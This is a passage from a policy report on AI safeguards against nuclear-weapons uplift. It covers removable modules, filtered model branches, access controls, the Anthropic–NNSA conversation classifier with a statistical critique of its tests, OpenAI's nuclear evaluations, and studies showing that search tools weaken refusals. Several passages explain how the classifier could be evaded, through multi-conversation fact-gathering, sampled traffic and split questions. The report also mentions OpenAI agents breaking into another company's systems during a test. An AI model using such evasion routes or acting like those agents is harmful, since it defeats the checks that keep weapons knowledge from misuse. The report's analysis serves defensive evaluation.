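A filter's leakage is 100% by this definition, because the model learns normally from any document the filter misses. The method's leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If this held for nuclear text in much larger models, the method would help with documents that a filter is likely to miss, such as badly scanned reports.

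The researchers then trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. At any given level of general ability, their method removed more biology knowledge than a filter that cut only biology articles or one that also cut medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It used about 5% more computing. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as for the broader filter, compared with 13 million for a model that had undergone RMU.

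None of the text was about nuclear weapons, and the models were too small for a test such as WMDP to be very informative. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt. A public version with open web search could therefore retrieve text on the subject its developer had removed.

### An off switch tested on nuclear physics

Anthropic's work on an off switch, which it did with the company AE Studio, is the only experiment of this kind here that included nuclear text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give the details. They add a small module of extra neurons for each restricted subject to every layer of the model. With only the nuclear module in use, the output of that part of a layer is

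output = general neurons + t × nuclear module

where t is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. As the researchers raised t from 0 to 1, the model's ability in the restricted subject rose steadily to about the normal level, and its general ability stayed the same. A developer could therefore give some users partial access.

The main test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. The nuclear text was open literature from the US Energy Department's research repository and a scientific preprint server. The researchers describe the subject as nuclear physics and do not mention weapon design. Their example sentence is about how a nucleus's energy changes as it moves towards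 splitting.

Each module adds about 6% to the number of parameters. Four modules that can each be switched on or off give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Producing the same 16 versions by filtering the training data would take 16 training runs.

To measure how much a model still knew, Roland and colleagues compared it with a baseline model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the baseline needed to predict the text equally well ÷ the baseline's full training

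A ratio of 1 means no loss. By this measure, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. Deletion was also about as hard to undo as filtering when the model was trained further on half a million tokens of the missing text, although the researchers expect a larger effort to recover some of the ability.

Deleting a module removed less than "off switch" suggests. In a smaller check with 200 million parameters, the ratio for subjects whose modules the researchers had deleted was still 0.69, so the model predicted text on those subjects as well as the baseline did 69% of the way through its training. Predicting a physics paper depends largely on ordinary English and general science, which deleting a module does not remove, and the researchers suspect that this dominates in small models. The ratio fell as they scaled up to 5 billion parameters, but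 larger models still predicted text on the removed subjects better than smaller ones did, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge in a post about the work. They measured only text prediction, so the results do not show how well any version would answer a nuclear question.

Freezing the model's general parameters while it learns from restricted text withholds more from the public but gives trusted users a weaker model. Anthropic's summary describes these parameters as frozen during that training, but in the 800-million-parameter test the program froze them only about half the time. A separate experiment on children's stories shows why. When the program always froze them, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for topics the user was supposed to have. When it never froze them, the ratios were 0.89 and 1.04.

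The modules still worked well when the researchers hid the labels on half the training text. The ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for a filter using the same labels. However, the researchers hid the labels at random and list other kinds of labelling error as an open question. Errors in nuclear text would probably not be random. A classifier trained on English reports might miss most Russian ones, leaving little labelled Russian text to start the right module learning.

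Roland and colleagues did not test a model that could search the web. On the forum LessWrong, someone asked whether the method would still be useful if a model could get the missing knowledge from its prompt. A reply argued that it would, because a company that hosts the model can monitor what enters the prompt, and because reading a whole subject each time uses a lot of computing. The 40 million nuclear tokens come to roughly 300 long books, and a million-token prompt would hold one-fortieth of them. With open search, then, the switch withholds broad familiarity with the subject, but a user can still look up a single public fact.

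Developers could also delete the modules before publishing a model's weights. According to AE Studio's company newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei cited the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. People who downloaded such a model could try to restore the knowledge in the same ways as with a model trained on filtered data. Specialists would have to use the full version on the developer's servers.

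A related method works on individual sources instead of subjects. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, assign each source its own combination of neurons from a shared pool, so that a developer can later remove what the model learned from that source alone. They tested it on Wikipedia articles. If a government withdraws a document after a model has been trained, this method might let the developer remove what the model learned from it, which filtering cannot do. But two copies of a report on different websites would presumably count as different sources, and the developer would have to find both.

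### Branching a filtered model

In reply to Wei, the *Deep Ignorance* co-author suggested training a copy of a filtered model further for registered specialists. This needs no special training technique. The general version, with knowledge up to perhaps the first year of a doctorate, would serve more than 99% of users. The specialists' copy would learn from the removed text and any other sensitive material the developer has. Both would then get the usual finishing steps.

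The extra training that gives specialists access to weapons knowledge is the same procedure an attacker would use to undo a filter. Because filtered knowledge is easy to restore, a developer that publishes its weights is exposed to this attack, but one that keeps its weights private can practically maintain a separate version for specialists.

Roland and colleagues compared the removable modules with two forms of branching, using the same nuclear physics papers. In one, they trained a complete copy of the model for each subject. In the other, they trained small add-ons, called adapters, for a single shared model. Both did about as well as the modules. Complete copies are wasteful to run if only a few people use each one. Adapters avoid this, but unlike the modules, they made the model worse when more than one was active. That would be a problem for someone who protects nuclear plants from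 hackers and needs both nuclear physics and cybersecurity. Adapters might also do worse with more text, since the researchers thought their small collections favoured adapters.

Open search would shrink the difference between the two versions. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, a filtered model with open search covered 91% of the facts and an unfiltered one covered 98%, so registration would add only seven percentage points. If the developer also restricted search for the general version, that version would cover 37%, and registration would add 61 points.

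The proposal assumes that a few scientists benefit from dangerous knowledge while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. That seems reasonable for biology, where one person with a laboratory might do great harm. But the people closest to building a nuclear weapon are likely to work for a state, and many of them are specialists who could register for access.

### A restricted library for trusted users

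A developer could also leave the weights alone and control what the model reads. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model consult databases of dual-use documents only when it is talking to a trusted user. This works only if the filtered model can use what it reads, so the developer could not apply circuit breaking to the shared model, because that would stop it from using the databases for trusted users too.

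When a model looks up documents in a library, the search software controls access to them. It can log every document the model reads for a user, and it can give an engineer access to the fuel-cycle documents but not the rest. The developer can add or delete a document in minutes without retraining the model.

O'Brien and colleagues did not build such a system. Their open-book test did not require models to search a library, and it did not cover nuclear topics. The filtered models scored slightly lower on the test, which suggests that a specialist might prefer a model trained on the literature.

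The scheme also has a particular problem with the open nuclear literature, because it is already public. If the general version can search the open web, it can find the same documents there, and the library restricts only the selection. The selection has some value, since the Energy Department withheld the Livermore physicists' reading list even though every item on it was unclassified. To restrict the documents themselves, the developer would have to keep them, and all their copies, out of the general version's search results.

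### Leaks between versions

A developer that runs two versions also has to prevent the restricted one from supplying the other.

| Design | Where the restricted knowledge is | What a thief gets from the general version's weights | How the developer withdraws one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable modules | Extra neurons in one model | Nothing restricted if the developer deleted the modules, everything if they were only switched off | Retrains the model |
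| Branched model | A second model or an adapter | Nothing restricted | Retrains the branch |
| Restricted library | A database outside the model | Nothing restricted | Deletes the file |

The table omits any restricted knowledge that leaked into the general weights during training. It also shows a drawback of the removable modules' main convenience. A company saves money by running one model for everybody and switching modules on for some users, but this puts the restricted knowledge on the same servers that handle public requests. A software error could switch on the wrong module, much as a wrong setting turned off Anthropic's classifiers for contractors.

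People can leak knowledge as well. A registered user can lend an account, post the answers online or use them to train another model. Posted answers may turn up in the general version's search results or in the text a developer collects to train its next model.

### Deciding who gets access

All these designs depend on identifying the right users. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes sorting knowledge by risk and asking for stronger proof of identity as the risk rises. In his biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Existing services can check identity for less than $2. He sees these checks mainly as a deterrent and a way to trace users after an incident.

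Wybitul wants the system to refuse ambiguous requests from unverified users by default. Otherwise, someone can split a dangerous question into a series of harmless-looking ones. The inconvenience might be small. He estimates that even if every question about pathogens required verification, only 0.85% of requests would be affected. He gives no figure for nuclear questions.

His system has to classify each answer the model writes. With a removable module or a branched model, the developer decides once per user, and an unverified user who words a question cleverly still gets a model without the restricted training. But that decision covers everything in the module. Roland and colleagues' nuclear module contained ordinary physics papers, so physics students would also have a weaker model with it switched off. Narrower modules might help. The method still worked with 20 topics when tested on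 children's stories, but reactor engineering and weapons physics overlap far more than two kinds of children's story do.

Many nuclear engineers could prove their profession, because plants and governments already vet their staff. A certificate shows who someone is and where they work, but not what they intend to do. An engineer in a covert weapons programme may have a real degree and a job at a power station. If a developer refuses certificates from certain countries, it will also exclude engineers there who only run reactors. Wybitul recognises that legitimate researchers would be shut out in countries where certificates are unavailable, and suggests that staff review such cases by hand. He also warns that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance. Some nuclear researchers would have good reason to worry about that, including people who investigate their own government's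 weapons plants.

Historians are harder to verify because nobody licenses them. Howard Morland was a freelance writer, and neighbours of weapons plants were among those who objected when the Energy Department's environmental reports disappeared in 2001. A rule that required a university post would exclude them. Historians may need special access less than engineers do, because much of their work is interpreting documents they have already found. A historian can paste a declassified report into the general version, which can probably read it well enough to help unless an output classifier blocks the conversation.

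## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the NNSA

An output classifier that blocked every mention of nuclear weapons would stop that historian along with anyone who wanted a bomb. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that it had built with the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories to tell such people apart. Of the safeguards described so far, it is the only one designed and tested specifically for nuclear weapons.

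### How the NNSA and Anthropic built it

The work began with red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could use it to help develop weapons, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. The tests needed that secrecy because only someone who knows what is classified can judge whether an answer reveals it, and a private company's staff generally don't know.

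Anthropic did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers got anything dangerous out of Claude. Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier afterwards, which suggests that both saw some risk, but they may have been preparing for more capable models.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing it with the company. This made the project possible but may also have limited the classifier. If the clearest sign that someone is making progress on a weapon is secret, the NNSA would have had to leave it out or describe it vaguely.

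Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier. The company did not say whether the teams trained a small model on labelled examples or gave a large model the list as written instructions. Chen and colleagues compared both approaches, among others, when they filtered training data.

The NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the NNSA's comments and repeated the process.

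This was a sensible compromise, but it probably made the test easier than real use. The prompts were based on the NNSA's own examples, so they resembled the conversations the agency already had in mind. Anthropic also did not say whether it used new prompts for the final round. If it reused earlier ones, the refinements may have suited those prompts better than new ones. In Anthropic's experiment on training data, scores on synthetic documents had poorly predicted how well a filter worked on a real corpus.

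### What the test figures imply

The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic did not publish the size of each group, but anyone can estimate it from these figures. Every mistake was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed, so the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal the miss rate of 5.2% multiplied by the share of prompts that were concerning:

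share of concerning prompts = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73%

Because Anthropic rounded its percentages, the share of concerning prompts could be anywhere from 71% to 75%. If the test used about 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and 80 benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the concerning ones. These counts are estimates, since Anthropic may not have used every prompt in the final test.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction r of benign prompts, the chance that it flags none of the 80 is

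chance of a perfect score = (1 − r)^80

If the true false-alarm rate is 3.7%, the chance of a perfect score is about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the perfect score is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 4%. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the test is too small to support that. The detection rate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of about 91% to 97%.

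The 96.2% accuracy also depends on the mix of prompts in the test, 73% of which were concerning. A classifier that flagged everything would be right 73% of the time on this test, but almost never in real use, where hardly anyone asks for help with a weapon. The 96.2% therefore does not predict how often the classifier will be right about real conversations.

A small false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms when concerning conversations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million conversations with a model about nuclear subjects are concerning. At the detection rate in the test, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The number of harmless conversations it would flag depends on the false-alarm rate, which the test could not measure precisely.

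| True false-alarm rate | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are concerning |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 1 in 2 |

All three rates are compatible with a perfect score on 80 prompts. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. A language model could easily write that many, but someone would still have to check that they were realistic and correctly labelled.

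### Use on real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The company said real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones, but the classifier still worked well.

In Anthropic's main example of a failure, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, which had renewed public interest in nuclear weapons. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews many flagged conversations together. The extra context revealed that people were discussing current events. A message about a country's weapons programme may be hard to interpret alone, but it is much easier to explain when many similar messages suddenly appear in the same week as a news story.

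The second step reviews only conversations that the classifier has already flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch anything the classifier missed. A genuine attempt that coincided with a news story might also be easier to overlook among hundreds of harmless conversations, although Anthropic reported no such case.

Anthropic also reports that some of its own red-teamers tested Claude with deliberately concerning prompts, not knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red-teamers wrote their prompts independently. But since they didn't know about the classifier, they weren't trying to get past it, and Anthropic did not say how many prompts they used. Anthropic ran a public challenge for its chemical-weapons classifiers but has not published anything similar for this one.

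Anthropic also has not published a detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to measure. Reviewers can find false alarms by checking the flagged conversations, but to find misses, the company would have to search the conversations that the classifier passed as harmless, very few of which would be concerning.

Running the classifier on only part of the traffic also lowers the chance of catching any one concerning conversation. Anthropic did not disclose the percentage. If it were 10%, for example, the chance would be about 9.5%, even at the detection rate in the test. If someone had 20 such conversations, each with the same independent chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one would be about 86%. The real chance would be lower, because someone whose wording gets past the classifier once will probably get past it again. Sampling is thus a reasonable way to notice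 a person who works on something for weeks, but it is much less likely to catch someone who needs only one answer.

### Whether it blocks, and what it reads

Accounts differ on what happens when the classifier detects a concerning conversation. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that the classifier can block such conversations and gave building nuclear reactors as an example. That example does not fit the classifier's purpose, since the NNSA chose its indicators partly to allow discussion of nuclear energy. Anthropic's own account mentions identifying, monitoring and flagging, but not blocking. In August 2025, the classifier most likely marked conversations for review.

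False alarms matter more when a classifier blocks messages than when it only flags conversations. Anthropic can run its second step on a flagged conversation later, and the user never notices the mistake. If the classifier blocks messages, the user is waiting for a reply, so the company can't wait for a batch of similar conversations to compare it with. A classifier with a 4% false-alarm rate might be tolerable as the first stage of a review, but it would annoy many engineers and students if it blocked them.

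Anthropic uses other classifiers to block messages about nuclear weapons. Its constitutional classifiers originally targeted only biological weapons, but the company described a wider scope for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* says that classifiers monitor inputs and outputs and block a narrow category of content connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that they may sometimes flag legitimate messages. It is unclear whether Anthropic built the NNSA's indicators into these filters.

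It is also unclear whether the nuclear classifier reads text that a search tool has fetched. Anthropic describes it in one place as identifying concerning queries and in others as sorting conversations, and does not mention search results. There are three main possibilities:

- If it reads only the user's messages, someone could ask for a plain summary of a page, and the classifier would not see what the page contained.
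- If it also reads Claude's answers, it could catch dangerous content that Claude repeated from a page. It could still miss a page that Claude had used without repeating the telling details.
- If it reads the fetched pages as well, it has the most information but also more harmless text to misjudge. A model answering a question about current events might fetch several articles about enrichment and warheads, and news about nuclear weapons had already caused false alarms.

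Anthropic's monitoring of "inputs and outputs" for Sonnet 4.5 might include fetched pages, because everything a model reads is technically an input, but the company may have meant only what the user types. Its synthetic test would not have settled this, since nothing in its description suggests that the prompts contained search results.

### Adoption by other developers

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that it planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. That is plausible for companies that host their own models, because the tool classifies conversations and does not depend on a model's internals.

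Five months later, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) listed classifiers as one possible safeguard, alongside removing information from models and tightening control of sensitive public information. It did not name any other developer that had adopted Anthropic's classifier. This is weak evidence that none had, because companies do not always announce their safeguards and the Forum is cautious about what it publishes on this subject. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* commits it to releasing material only after expert review, since a publication could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. Publishing the NNSA's indicators, for example, would help people word their questions to avoid detection.

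The partnership became uncertain in 2026. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, and wanted assurances that the military would not use it to employ weapons without human involvement or for mass domestic surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company's technology and given them six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of the technology. The outcome of the review is unclear.

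Anthropic already has the indicators, so it could keep running the classifier without the NNSA's help, but it would struggle to keep the indicators up to date. New models may help with things that NNSA staff did not test in 2024, and Anthropic's own staff could not tell which new answers come close to classified information. Any company that adopted the classifier would have the same difficulty if it lost access to the agency.

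### Secrets and public sources

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, told WIRED that the classifier may have nothing to protect. According to the institute's summary of her argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal. On this view, Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon is "both a magic trick and security theater".

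Her premise is probably close to the truth. Anthropic trains its models largely on public text, and nobody has suggested that it had access to classified weapon designs. The premise could still be wrong, because governments have published sensitive documents by mistake, as the United States did with the Iraqi papers in 2006, and a model may have learned from a surviving copy. But if those few documents were the whole problem, a developer would do better to search its training data for them than to monitor conversations.

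The stronger reply is that a model might help someone by assembling public sources, even if it has no secret information. The Livermore physicists used open literature to produce a design that weapons experts judged workable. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who called himself an average or below-average physics student, also designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* recounts that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

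This history shows that a collection of public information can be more sensitive than its parts, at least in the government's judgement. It doesn't show that Phillips's design would have worked, because officials could classify a student's paper as Restricted Data without finding that it was correct. Both cases also weaken the argument for the classifier in one respect, since the people involved assembled the public sources without a model.

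Nobody has published a measurement of a model's marginal uplift for nuclear weapons. The closest experiment used stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. The NNSA's red-teaming may have produced evidence about nuclear weapons, but any such evidence remains secret. Khlaaf's argument therefore has a good answer in principle, but outsiders cannot tell how much that answer matters in practice.

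If the danger lies in assembling public facts, it is the hardest kind for the classifier to detect. A request for a complete weapon design is easy to recognise, but someone who gathers facts over many weeks can ask questions that each look like coursework, and the indicators might not apply to any single conversation. The second review step would not help, because it covers only conversations that the classifier has flagged. Anthropic did not say whether its synthetic prompts included projects spread over several conversations.

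Anthropic could make the classifier easier to judge by publishing the risk model behind it, which would describe who might misuse Claude, what they lack and how Claude might supply it. In its announcement, Anthropic warned of "dangerous technical knowledge" but did not elaborate. A state with trained physicists, a terrorist group and a curious student would ask different questions, and a classifier tuned to one might miss another. A company could describe these people in general terms without revealing the indicators.

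The Frontier Model Forum has come closer to describing such a risk model, though for a different part of the problem. In 2025 it held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation on the security of civilian nuclear material and plants. The experts there ranked the theft of weapons-usable material and the sabotage of a plant as the worst outcomes. They thought AI could help an attacker by combining scattered public information about a plant's layout, operations or suppliers, by refining an attack plan, and by deceiving staff. The Forum concluded that an attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, rather than knowledge. It suggested that testing and strengthening plant security might therefore be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do.

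These are opinions from a discussion among experts, and the Forum calls them preliminary. The workshops did not cover weapon design, partly because it requires classified information, so they do not show that help with design is harmless. But they suggest that a classifier for weapons development might not recognise a conversation in which someone researches a plant's suppliers, shift patterns and fences without mentioning a weapon. Anthropic has not revealed whether the NNSA's indicators cover such questions, which could also come from a journalist, a contractor or a worried neighbour.

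## Hosted models that search the web

Anthropic's nuclear classifier checks conversations, but a company that hosts a model can also control what the model reads, because its own software runs the searches. OpenAI tested its deep research product on nuclear questions, with web browsing switched on, before releasing it in February 2025. Deep research runs on an early version of o3, which OpenAI trained to search, follow links, read PDFs and images, and write long reports with sources. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can also use a visual browser, run code and open files in a user's accounts.

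### Nuclear questions for a model with a browser

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT. One has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics that matter for proliferation. The other has 87 harder questions that require expert knowledge, calculation or connections between fields. They cover subjects such as radioactive sources, sabotage of nuclear plants, enrichment and improvised weapons. OpenAI has published neither set, so the model could not look up the answer key.

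On the 222 questions, deep research with browsing scored about 3% higher than o1, an earlier reasoning model. If that means three percentage points, the difference is about seven questions. OpenAI had previously found that o1 scored 20% higher than the older GPT-4o on the same questions. Most of the improvement therefore came with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and a newer model and a browser together added little.

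Deep research scored 74% on the 87 harder questions (about 64 correct), the highest of the models OpenAI tested. With so few questions, a different set of equal difficulty could easily move the score by nine points. OpenAI gave expert scores for several of its biology tests but none for the nuclear ones, so the 74% does not show whether the model matches a specialist. OpenAI also did not discuss how much browsing contributed to either score.

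OpenAI concluded that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It cautioned that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess certain steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Energy Department. It had given the same warning about o1. OpenAI also based its conclusion on the difficulty of getting fissile material and the plants to process it. That argument is sound, but it would apply to any model, regardless of its test scores.

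OpenAI had also filtered the training data to remove sensitive text that could help CBRN proliferation. It did not test a version of the model trained without the filter, so it is unclear whether the filter lowered the nuclear scores.

### What browsing added

OpenAI compared deep research's scores on biology tests with and without browsing, and most of the differences were small. Browsing raised the score by about three points on WMDP's biology questions, to 90%. It added four points on unpublished questions about tacit knowledge, from 68% to 72%, and one point on a test of correcting laboratory protocols, from 27% to 28%. These tests probably understate the value of search, because a model that already answers 87% of WMDP's questions from memory has few left to look up.

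Search helps more when the answer is in an obscure publication. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a test by SecureBio, the non-profit that also tested gpt-oss. Its staff picked ten very hard biology questions that o3 usually got wrong and that required a thorough literature search, for example because only one publication contained the answer. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions chosen this way cannot give a precise estimate, but answering them is much more like finding an old technical report than a general quiz is. SecureBio's virologists also noticed that the agent gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach.

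OpenAI's deep research model solved 56.8% of college-level hacking challenges when it could browse the web. When OpenAI excluded attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online, the rate fell to 39%, roughly what it achieved without browsing. OpenAI calls this contamination because the test was supposed to measure hacking skill. For nuclear weapons, the concern is that a model will find an answer someone has already published, so a similar result would be evidence of that risk.

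OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helps novices more than a search engine. Participants without a biology background took two 60-minute quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and the other with those resources plus ChatGPT agent. OpenAI graded the long answers for accuracy and completeness.

| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with it |
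|---|---|---|
| Abrin (a plant toxin) | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and did not find one. A moderate effect is still possible, because the ranges include gains of up to about 15 points on the abrin quiz. The participants used the agent with its safeguards on, so the quizzes measured how much the guarded product added. The results can't show whether the novices gained little because search engines were good enough or because the agent refused to help. A third group with an unguarded agent would have separated the two explanations.

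No comparable study has measured what a model with web search adds for nuclear weapons. Researchers used the nuclear question sets to test the model alone, and nobody answered the questions using a search engine.

### Whether OpenAI still tracks nuclear risk

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as one category. OpenAI still used this framework to rate deep research "medium" on CBRN, but focused its testing on chemistry and biology because it thought those weapons had the lowest barriers to entry.

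In 2025 OpenAI separated nuclear risks from biological and chemical ones. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* kept biology and chemistry as a Tracked Category and listed "Nuclear and Radiological" among the Research Categories, which are areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and better tests for the Research Categories. When it launched ChatGPT agent a few months later, it ran extensive biological tests and no nuclear ones, although the new product could do everything deep research could and more.

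Recent system cards follow the same division. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 divides the capability assessment into biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the framework. Its biological and chemical rating is one level lower, at "High", according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one set of tests that uses adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity to try to get past the model's refusals.

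A separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does name chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks as a key category, alongside cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The broader category may therefore reflect the wording of those laws more than any new testing of models for nuclear risks.

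The answer could change again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI is revising it for cybersecurity reasons, so the rules on nuclear weapons may not change at all.

Other developers differ on whether their safeguards cover nuclear weapons. Anthropic has a nuclear classifier, and since Claude Sonnet 4.5 its filters have covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The red lines that Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote for open-weight models do not cover nuclear weapons.

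There is a reasonable case for giving nuclear weapons lower priority, since obtaining material is a much greater obstacle to building a nuclear weapon than a biological one. But the change has made it harder to track what newer models can do. OpenAI's models have improved greatly since February 2025, but deep research's score of 74% is still the most recent nuclear result in this report for a model that searches the web.

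### Search weakens refusals

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained to refuse harmful requests still refuse them when given a search tool. The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and four small open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each received the same harmful requests without search, with a tool that searched only Wikipedia, and with tools that searched the open web. The researchers also tested "uncensored" versions of the four open models, with the internal signals that produce refusals removed. A separate model graded the answers, and the researchers found substantial agreement between samples of its grades and human judgement.

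The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models refused in two collections, XSTest and SafeArena. The figures are averages of the individual models' results.

| Set-up | XSTest | SafeArena |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 97% | 84% |
| Wikipedia only | 80% | 63% |
| Open web | 78% | 61% |
| Open web, with safety instructions | 86% | 70% |
| Uncensored version, no search (four models) | 52% | 35% |

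The open-web rows come from one of the two web tools that Yu and colleagues tried, and the other gave similar results. The safety instructions told the model to consider ethical and legal concerns before writing a search query and to check its answer afterwards. These instructions restored about two-fifths of the lost refusals on each collection.

Yu and colleagues claim that models with search often behave less safely than uncensored models without it. Their results on bias support this in some cases, but their results on harmful requests mostly do not. Every open model refused more often with a search tool than its uncensored version did without one. Adding search still caused a large drop in refusals.

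Further tests with one of the models, Llama 3.2, suggested that the content of the retrieved text was not the main cause of the drop in refusals. Fetching a single Wikipedia document lowered refusals noticeably, and fetching ten at each of four steps lowered them only slightly more. Better search results did not make the model less safe. Yu and colleagues suggest that giving the model a tool with instructions to fetch and summarise leads it to treat a request as a research task, or that these instructions compete with its safety training. In their tests, Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters also refused less often when given search.

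These models are much weaker than the ones companies sell in 2026, and the main results do not separate weapons questions from other harmful requests. A fall in refusals also does not mean an equal rise in dangerous answers. On a five-point safety scale, the average for XSTest fell only from 4.9 to 4.6 with open search, though for SafeArena it fell from 4.5 to 3.8. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models inside software built for scientific work with the same models on their own. It found that the software often changed their refusal rates, but that a low refusal rate did not establish what the remaining answers contained.

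*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) found a similar effect when it paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages. Even pages that carried warnings or argued against the harmful act raised the models' compliance by an average of 25% compared with no search. Several defences built into the search process did not remove the problem.

Removing dangerous pages from the search results would therefore keep the information on those pages from the model, but the model would still refuse less often than it did before it could search. A developer that relies on refusals should measure them with the search tool running.

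### Blocked sites

A blocked-site list is the simplest retrieval control. The search software checks each page's address against the list before fetching the page, and skips any match. OpenAI included a blocklist among deep research's safeguards against disallowed content and invasions of privacy. It also stops ChatGPT agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activities. OpenAI has not published these lists, and its descriptions do not mention nuclear documents.

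OpenAI's privacy tests come closest to measuring the blocklist's effect. On 55 hand-written test requests, deep research followed the company's personal-data rules 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a version OpenAI called "rails free". The difference presumably reflects other measures as well as the blocklist.

Deep research also could not visit web addresses that it had constructed itself. OpenAI added this rule so that a malicious page could not trick the model into leaking private data in a web address. The rule would probably also prevent a user from directing the model to a document that did not appear in its search results.

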